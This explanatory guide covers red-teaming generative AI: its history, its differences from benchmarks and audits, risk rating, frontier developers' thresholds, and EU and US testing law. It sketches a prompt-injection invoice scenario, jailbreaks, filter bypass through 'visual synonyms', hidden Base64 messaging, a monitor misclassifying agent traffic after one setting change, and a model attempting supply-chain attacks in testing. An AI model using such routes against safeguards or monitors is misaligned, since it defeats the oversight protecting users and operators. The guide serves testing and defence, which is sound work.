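# Red-teaming generative AI systems: matching internal and external testing to the level of risk

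## What red teaming is and who carries it out

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing. People, often using software, try to make an AI system misbehave or cause harm so that the organisation responsible for it can find problems before attackers or customers do. Armies used the method first, and computer security specialists adopted it later. Since 2022 it has also become a common step in releasing generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or computer code.

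Testers may work for the developer that builds the model or system, the deployer that puts it to use for customers or staff, or neither. In each case, the basic cycle is that a tester tries something and records what happened, and somebody then changes the system.

### From an attempt to a fix

In one simple case, testers speaking with OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). OpenAI asks its testers to document what they find, usually in a set format that commonly includes the exact input and output, the category of problem, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester arrived at the rating. Staff then work out whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, they must decide whether to write one or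 change what they want the model to do.

The case against voice imitation was fairly clear, because it carries a risk of fraud and the product should speak only in its preset voices anyway. OpenAI used the red-team data to build protections and a test that detects when the output departs from the preset voice.

Some definitions of red teaming include fixing the problems it finds. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) adds that somebody must also check that the fix has not introduced new problems, and treats an exercise without such follow-up as merely performative.

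### Where the term comes from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union.

The military meaning later widened. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, used the term for stand-in adversaries, devil's advocates and sources of independent judgement that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. In one example, small groups of young officers and civil servants built countermeasures to American missile defences from commercial parts, without access to classified information. Several of the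 devices reached flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the work had much impact on the missile defence programme.

The term took on a narrower meaning in computer security. The US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to probe classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired similar groups, called "tiger teams". The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attacks on an organisation's defences in order to improve those defences.

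Red teaming language models involved a different target and, at first, different testers. Ganguli and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic, recruited 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and get it to behave badly. At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks collected. The researchers used the workers' choices to train a second model that scores replies for harmfulness. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

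In October 2023, the US government defined AI red-teaming in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. These flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential for misuse. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods would "most often" do the testing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition was broader than the usual security one because it did not strictly require an attack.

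President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but Majumdar and colleagues still use a close paraphrase of its wording as their working definition. The definition's breadth is a drawback for anyone buying a test, because a supplier could run a routine quality check that lacks the adversarial element distinguishing red teaming and still call it red teaming.

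### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

Companies often discuss several other exercises alongside red teaming in their safety documents. The easiest way to distinguish them is by the question each tester is trying to answer.

| Exercise | Question | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does the model score on a fixed set of tasks? | Give every model the same tasks and scoring |
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do this at all, given serious effort to draw it out? | Provide good tools, instructions and a generous budget |
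| Safeguard test | Do the protections hold against a particular kind of attacker? | Attack a stated configuration with stated resources |
| Red teaming | How could this system fail or cause harm, including in ways nobody has listed? | Explore, adapt and pursue whatever works |
| Audit | Are the company's claims about its system and practices true? | Check non-public records, interview staff, review processes |

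A safeguard is any protection against misuse or failure, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, monitoring, or checking user accounts. Safeguard tests are easy to confuse with capability evaluations, but refusals mean different things in each. If a model refuses to answer a set of dangerous questions, the refusals count as successes in a safeguard test but as measurement errors in a capability evaluation, because they hide what the model could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing and how many of their samples were spoiled by refusals.

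Red teaming overlaps with safeguard testing, since a red team can supply the attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its expert red team found a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works across many requests. The team found it through open-ended exploration, but the result also served as a narrower test of whether the safeguards would hold.

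An open-ended exercise can prove that a failure exists, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet it. To measure that frequency, *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks under partly controlled conditions. Benchmarks produce comparable numbers with little effort, but only for problems that somebody thought to put in the dataset.

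### Why testing the model is not enough

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its tools, filters, data and interface. Customers and attackers interact with the whole system.

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 shows the difference. A language model turned users' requests into the final prompts for the image model, and OpenAI tested whether that language model would refuse or rewrite requests that broke its policies. A tester who examined only the image model would have missed one of the system's main protections. Testing only the model can also miss weaknesses. The model in an assistant that reads a company's email might refuse every harmful request that a user types but still follow a malicious instruction in an incoming message. The damage would depend on whether the surrounding software lets the assistant send mail, open files or make payments.

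*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues from a security perspective that attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is AI or ordinary software. Individually safe components can combine into a vulnerable system, while proper controls can keep a system secure even if it contains an insecure component. Practice has lagged behind this argument. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming, in which none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported any of the preparatory scanning and vulnerability analysis that security teams treat as standard.

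Test results also depend on which version of the system is tested. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early model without safeguards can reveal its underlying capabilities but does not show how safe the eventual product will be. Tests with the safeguards switched on assess residual risk, the risk that remains despite those protections. Only the released system has everything running, including policy enforcement, and by then the public is already using it. A deployer that buys a well-tested model and adds its own documents, tools and instructions has built a system that nobody has tested.

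AI agents work through a task in many steps using tools. The software used to test them, called the harness, affects the outcome because it gives the model its tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts. OpenAI notes that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes with a simpler harness.

Majumdar and colleagues would widen the scope further by starting red teaming before development begins, with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. Few commercial engagements are likely to go that far, but a deployer can ask itself the question at no cost.

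### Manual, automated and mixed testing

In manual testing, people write the inputs and judge the responses. They can notice something odd and adjust what they try next, which makes them good at finding problems that nobody predicted. For example, testers of GPT-4 discovered that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then commissioned further evaluations of whether one model could pass hidden text to another. Manual testing is slow and expensive, and reading harmful material puts a strain on testers.

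Automated testing uses a language model or a set of templates to generate inputs, and often a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into categories) to grade the replies. Ganguli and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models replaced human attackers and uncovered offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private training data. Automation makes it practical to run thousands of attempts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited behaviour under stated conditions. The reliability of that rate depends on the accuracy of the grader and the range of attacks tried.

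Mixed testing passes work between people and software. For DALL-E 3, human testers first found gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like theirs and used a GPT-4 classifier to check how the system responded, which gave the company a test it could repeat at low cost.

### What testers look for

Harmful output, the most familiar class of failure, covers abusive, false or discriminatory text, explicit images, and advice that could hurt the reader. It can occur without an attacker, as GPT-4o's voice imitation showed.

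Misuse by experts is harder to test. A system could help a capable person plan a cyberattack or develop a weapon, but a lay tester cannot tell whether its technical answers would work. OpenAI brought in scientists to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is.

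In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect its actions. The user is then a victim and may see nothing unusual. Data leakage is the release of information that the system should keep private. Schwartz and colleagues define it as the exposure of sensitive training data, but in a business system, customer records connected to the model are an equally obvious target.

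An agent may also do harm without any attacker, by taking actions its developers never intended. Sinha and colleagues liken this to an insider threat, because the software itself acts as the adversary. Testers have to inspect the agent's actions, such as changing files and sending messages, as well as the text it produces.

Few exercises cover all five classes equally. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current work favours risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulatory requirements or that have caused public controversy. A buyer should therefore compare the classes a supplier tested with what the system can do. For example, an agent with access to a payment account needs a test of autonomous actions, which is hardly necessary for a chatbot with no tools.

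### Who does the testing

The product team is the most internal tester. Its engineers know the design and can test every day, but they tend to share the assumptions that produced the faults. A separate in-house red team has much of the same access but reports to a different manager. Ahmad and colleagues find internal teams useful early on and when intellectual property or legal concerns make outside testing impractical.

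Contracted experts may be individual specialists, academic groups or commercial red-teaming firms. They bring knowledge that the AI company lacks, for instance of medicine, law or a region's politics. In its external campaigns, OpenAI generally sets the initial priorities, decides which version the testers see and writes their instructions.

An independent evaluator chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions. METR and Apollo Research evaluate OpenAI's models from outside, and since GPT-5 the company has let them read the models' reasoning traces, which are records of intermediate reasoning during a test. Government institutes such as the UK's have public authority, though they too may depend on a company's cooperation. A June 2026 US executive order provides for voluntary government testing within 30 days of a model's public release, according to The Record's *White House unveils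 pared-back AI executive order*.

Public competitions admit people with no security training. Schwartz and colleagues value these competitions for finding failures that specialists overlook, particularly across languages and cultures. Uninvited researchers work without a contract or a briefing, usually on the same product customers use. The Defense Science Board called the military equivalent "free red teaming". Its examples included an MIT professor's analysis of how well Patriot missiles performed in the 1991 Gulf War.

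This order is only approximate, because "external" describes who employs the tester, and independence depends on much more than that. In the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries that the institute used to try its jailbreak. The finding is still real, but the company helped set the terms of a government test. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that outside testers often have research or business interests, and that early access to a model can give them an advantage. Testers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

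The Defense Science Board saw that military red teams, whose members could come from inside or outside the organisation, could lose their independence. A team could be "captured" by the bureaucracy, or could give up its independence unprompted by trying to guess what the sponsor wanted. A consultancy faces both risks if it tests only what its client specifies and delivers a confidential report that the client can ignore.

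The Board's best example of a durable red team was an internal one, which the US Navy had run since the early 1970s to find weaknesses in its own missile submarines. The team had stable funding, detailed access to the submarine programme and freedom to criticise it. It answered to a senior official outside that programme's chain of command, who could order corrections.

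## Setting the risk level and finding the legal minimum

A system's risk level combines how likely the system is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be. It determines how much testing the system needs and how independent the testers should be. The law sets a separate minimum, which often depends on other things, such as the computing power used to train the model or the developer's revenue. A company can meet every legal duty and still run a dangerous system that nobody has tested properly, so it makes sense to set the risk level before finding the legal minimum.

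### Making a first rating

A company can do the first risk rating on paper, before red-teaming begins. A good starting point is the list of risk factors in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter is aimed at developers of the most advanced models, but most of the factors apply equally to a hospital's chatbot.

The assessor should begin by asking whom the system could harm and how, including people who never use it, such as job applicants whom a screening tool ranks. Writing each answer as a short scenario helps, because a broad term like "security" is too vague to rate or test. For example, a red team can act out a scenario in which a fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions and the company's assistant pays it.

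The next factor is severity, which includes how reversible the harm is. An insurer can usually recover a mistaken payment, at some cost, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history to strangers. The Commission's list also includes harms that spread faster than anyone can respond and harms that trigger other harms.

Likelihood depends partly on how much the system is used. A system that gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations will give about ten a day if it holds 10 million conversations a day. Likelihood also depends on which tools the system can use and whether a person approves its actions before they take effect. The assessor should then consider who might attack the system, how skilled they are and what they would gain.

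The assessor also needs to know how far the system's safety depends on its safeguards. The simplest way to find out is to rate the system twice, first assuming the safeguards fail and then assuming they work. A large gap between the ratings means that safety depends heavily on the safeguards, so the red team should concentrate on attacking them. Developers who sign the EU code make a similar comparison and commit to testing each safeguard in proportion to how much their release decision relies on it.

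Here is how the questions apply to two invented systems at an insurance company.

| Question | Chatbot that answers staff questions about the handbook | Agent that reads claims and pays customers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could it harm, and how? | Employees who follow wrong advice | Customers whose claims it rejects or whose records it leaks, and the insurer through fraud |
| How badly? | Inconvenience, occasionally lost pay | Hardship, exposure of medical details, large losses |
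| Can anyone undo the harm? | Almost always | Payments sometimes, leaks never |
| How many people does it reach? | 400 | 2 million |
| What tools does it hold? | Search of one set of documents | Email, customer records, payments |
| Who might attack it? | A curious employee | Organised fraudsters, who can send it documents |
| Rating if the safeguards fail | Low | High |
| Rating if the safeguards work | Low | Medium |

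Three levels are enough for most buyers. A system is low-risk if the worst credible outcome is minor and easy to fix. It is medium-risk if it could seriously harm a few people or cause lesser harm to many. It is high-risk if it could credibly kill or permanently injure people, or do serious, irreversible harm to many.

The worst scenario should set the level for the whole system, because averaging could hide a medical records leak among a dozen trivial scenarios. A catastrophic scenario should stay at the high level even if it seems unlikely, since early guesses about likelihood are too rough to justify lowering the rating. The Commission's text allows a simple label, a matrix of probability against impact, or numerical ranges. A written record of the reasons matters more than the format, because it lets somebody else challenge the rating later.

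### Rating a system before anyone has tested it

In this procedure, the amount of testing depends on the rating, but a good rating needs test results, especially on what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The solution is to rate the system provisionally, run light tests at points fixed in advance, and re-rate it as results come in.

Much of the evidence for a provisional rating already exists. The Commission's text suggests using incident databases, published research, expert interviews and consultation with people the model might affect. A deployer can also ask the developer for its test results on the same model. Where evidence is missing, the assessor should choose the higher rating. For instance, the claims agent should keep its high rating until somebody has tested its safeguards.

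Under the EU code, developers choose the trigger points for light tests, and can base these points on elapsed time, training compute, development stage, user access or the tools the model can use. The tests can be automated and need not meet the standards of a full evaluation, because they are only meant to show whether a closer look is necessary. A deployer could run a fixed set of a few hundred attacks whenever its supplier updates the model, and call in a red team if the attack success rate rises.

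Some events justify a new rating whatever the light tests find. Adapted from the code to suit a deployer, they are:

- The model changes, whether through further training or a switch to a new version.
- The system gains a tool, a data source or more computing time for each answer.
- The company opens the system to new users, connects it to other software or stops requiring human approval.
- A serious incident or near miss involves this system or a similar one.
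- A new attack or a better test method casts doubt on earlier results.

If the change is deliberate, signatories of the code must finish the new assessment before they release the change. They also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

Tests sometimes cannot settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's top threshold for cyberattack capability, so OpenAI scaled up its safeguard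 testing to suit a model that had. Both companies acted much as if the threshold had been crossed. This approach sometimes leads to unnecessary tests, but testing too little would be a worse mistake.

### How far one upgrade can move a rating

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results for three OpenAI models that show how quickly a rating can go out of date. The institute tested them on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network where testers can stage attacks). As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an earlier range that simulated a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

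Zero Energy was a much harder target. The AI Security Institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes it as a corporate network that had undergone a security design review and contained no intentionally planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, whose twelfth run was stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem.

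If a company upgraded its agent from Sol to GPT-6 Astra but kept the same permissions and users, the agent would be far more able to break into the surrounding network if something went wrong. A risk rating based on Sol would no longer describe the system.

However, the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so its result belongs in the rating that assumes the safeguards have failed, not directly in the rating of the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An alert company would be harder to break into, but the test did not measure how much harder.

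An all-or-nothing target can also make a steady improvement look sudden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks graded by difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a task in the top "elite" grade. The improvement is large on both tests, but Irregular's figures show that Sol could already do some of this work, so anyone who took its failures on Zero Energy as proof that it was harmless would have rated its risk too low.

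A supplier can also change a model without renaming it. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model), which performed better and became the first to complete both ranges then in use. A deployer's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes to the underlying model, even when the product keeps its name.

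How often to re-rate a system depends on how fast the relevant capability is growing. The institute tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year. A yearly review may suit the handbook chatbot but is too slow for an agent with access to a company's network.

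Stronger models also raise the risk to systems that do not use them, because attackers can use those models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. Any earlier answer to "Who might attack it?" needs another look, even at a company that has not updated its own AI for a year.

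### Thresholds at the largest developers

The largest developers have their own schemes for rating catastrophic risks. These schemes set thresholds in advance, each describing a capability that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cover overlapping dangers but lead to different kinds of testing.

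| Developer and version | Capabilities with thresholds | Testing and review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Automated capability tests with in-depth reviews, then checks that safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Red teaming and bug bounties, a risk report every three to six months, external review in limited cases |
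| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Early-warning tests, then review of a written safety case |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each capability. A capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to The Decoder, an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are enough, but management makes the final decision.

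A model reaches Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result is relevant mainly to the second criterion, since the network was well protected but simulated.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that version 2 gave no details of its capability tests and had yet to specify what would happen when a model reached the Critical level. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). A threshold is less useful to outsiders if they cannot tell in advance which tests a model must pass after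 reaching it.

Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a result like Zero Energy would have no obvious place in it.

The most demanding plans are for the automated-research threshold. One plan is for an internal red team to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in the company's bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met a version of this goal in October, for filters that block help with biological weapons.

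Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. At least one external reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at the company, can also request a review.

Whether a model has crossed that threshold is not always clear. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document issued a day earlier, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. But the rule on external review depends on whether a *model* has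 crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that the rule does not yet apply.

A high rating can also lead a developer to delay a release. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" mark the points at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI uses the word "critical" differently. Google DeepMind runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company reviews it before an external launch. For the most advanced AI research levels, the company also reviews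 large-scale internal use.

All three schemes rate what a model can do, but a deployer needs to know what a whole system might do in a particular setting. A model rated High for cyber capability may pose little danger in a recipe app with no tools, while a much weaker model could wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits. Developers' ratings are good evidence for a deployer's own assessment but cannot replace it.

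Deployers should also note which version of a policy a developer applied. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

### The EU code, step by step

Company thresholds and legal categories do not always match. OpenAI covers its compliance with California's law and the EU code in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

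The EU's main threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing.

The code of practice is a voluntary, recognised way for developers to comply with the Act. Those who do not sign it must show that they comply by other adequate means. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. The chapter applies to models, so an insurer does not take on these duties just by building an agent on somebody else's model.

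A developer that signs starts testing during development with the light evaluations at trigger points. If these raise concerns, the developer broadens its assessment or starts a full one.

The developer must in any case carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market. It identifies the risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It then tests the model for each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add protections and assess the model again before going ahead.

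The tests must include open-ended exploration as well as set tasks. They also require serious elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's strongest performance or worst behaviour. At a minimum, testers should match the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse the model. The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. A buyer can still reasonably ask why a supplier needed only three.

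Both the internal team and independent external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators may not depend on the developer financially or operationally, or answer to its management. One of the code's two exceptions applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then count the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

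The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
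3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk has grown.

The reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

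This exception saves companies from repeating expensive tests on a minor variant. But it relies on the developer's own comparison, and light benchmarks can miss a new kind of failure. The third condition helps only if the developer has looked for such failures. Allowing older models as references is less of a concern, because a new frontier model will usually outscore them.

The developer sends its results to the AI Office by release, although the office can allow up to 15 extra business days if it receives an interim report. If the developer used either exception, it must justify this in the full report. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

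### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use, so a modest model that ranks job applicants can qualify even though a frontier model that writes advertising slogans usually does not. The listed high-risk uses also include credit scoring, school admissions and parts of policing.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attempts to manipulate the system's inputs or training data. Providers would find it hard to demonstrate that protection without some adversarial testing, but the Act does not require red-teaming. Most providers of listed high-risk systems may check their own compliance. Outside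 bodies are involved mainly with biometric systems and with products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices.

Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, can take on the provider's duties, including testing.

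Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. Companies should check the current consolidated text before planning around any of these dates. The general-purpose duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025.

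### Duties to test and duties to disclose in the United States

EU law requires companies both to test their systems and to disclose their testing, while the main US state laws on frontier models rely on disclosure. A duty to disclose only requires a company to report what testing it did, which may be very little.

| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, including adversarial testing | Mainly to regulators |
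| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, against measures set in advance | Technical records for authorities, instructions for deployers |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | To the public and the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| US voluntary framework, August 2026 | None | None |
| NIST's generative AI profile | None, but recommends testing | None |

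California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

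Even so, the law can make a voluntary test compulsory. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises a red-team exercise and then skips it risks a civil penalty. This gives companies a reason to carry out the tests they promise, but also to word those promises vaguely.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law applies to a business merely because it uses another company's model.

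Neither state's law requires a third-party audit. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual independent audits. Illinois legislators have considered audit requirements for large developers, so a company should confirm the current position there before assuming that no state requires an audit. New York City already requires deployers of certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias.

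Federal testing is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the June 2026 executive order led to a testing framework, which the White House completed by August. The tests take place before advanced models are released more widely and measure how well they can carry out cyberattacks. They do not cover biased decisions, leaks of personal data or most of the other harms a deployer has to consider, so a deployer can infer little about those risks from a model's participation.

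In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls on Congress to go further, with legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and would place evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees (Amodei, 2026). He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also advocated steps like placing evaluators inside companies. For now, such steps depend on each company's consent.

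NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, may be the most useful federal document for an ordinary American deployer. It is voluntary and covers 12 kinds of risk, from false statements and privacy breaches to help with weapons. It recommends red teaming for threats such as prompt injection and suggests that teams include people from varied backgrounds as well as technical experts. It also warns that existing pre-deployment tests may not reflect how people will use a system, and advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them.

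## Choosing internal testers, external testers or both

For most AI systems, the law lets the company decide who does the testing. A company that hires external testers still needs internal ones to explain the system, check the fixes and repeat the tests after every update, so the harder decision is when internal testers alone are no longer enough.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) ranks testers by independence, from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). A consultancy that tests whatever its client asks it to test is only second-party on that scale.

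### What insiders do better

Internal testers can start before external ones, testing a model during training or a chatbot while it is a prototype, when the design is still easy to change. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's staff can set the first priorities for a campaign because they have already seen early evaluation results and know how the company built the model. The internal testers' findings then help external testers choose useful places to start.

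Internal testers also know where to look for weaknesses. An engineer may remember that the team added the payment tool in a hurry, or that the output filter skips attachments. External testers could take a week to discover either fact, at the client's expense.

Speed matters most when a developer is fixing flaws. An internal tester can show a flaw to the responsible engineer in the morning and attack the repair in the afternoon. Outsiders first need a contract, accounts and often security vetting. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators working on a developer's premises may also need company-managed devices, supervised rooms and escorts. All of these take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff.

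Confidentiality is easier to protect in-house. Remote evaluation often exposes access credentials over the internet, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who stole them might be able to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or remove its safety controls. This danger mainly concerns frontier developers that grant deep access. A bank or hospital has more reason to worry about customer or patient records, and it can avoid most of that risk by using invented records in the test system.

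### What outsiders do better

No company can employ an expert in everything. For GPT-4, OpenAI's priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 it needed people who understood misleading images and bias in how pictures represent people. A deployer's needs can change just as much between products, and hiring an outside toxicologist for two weeks costs far less than employing one all year.

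Outsiders also think about a system differently. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers got past DALL-E's protections against sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like the prohibited content. OpenAI strengthened the protections before release. People who design a filter may focus on forbidden words and miss an attack that uses none of them.

Charnock and colleagues report a more recent case, in which a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown flaws. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, making it much less likely to monitor that traffic.

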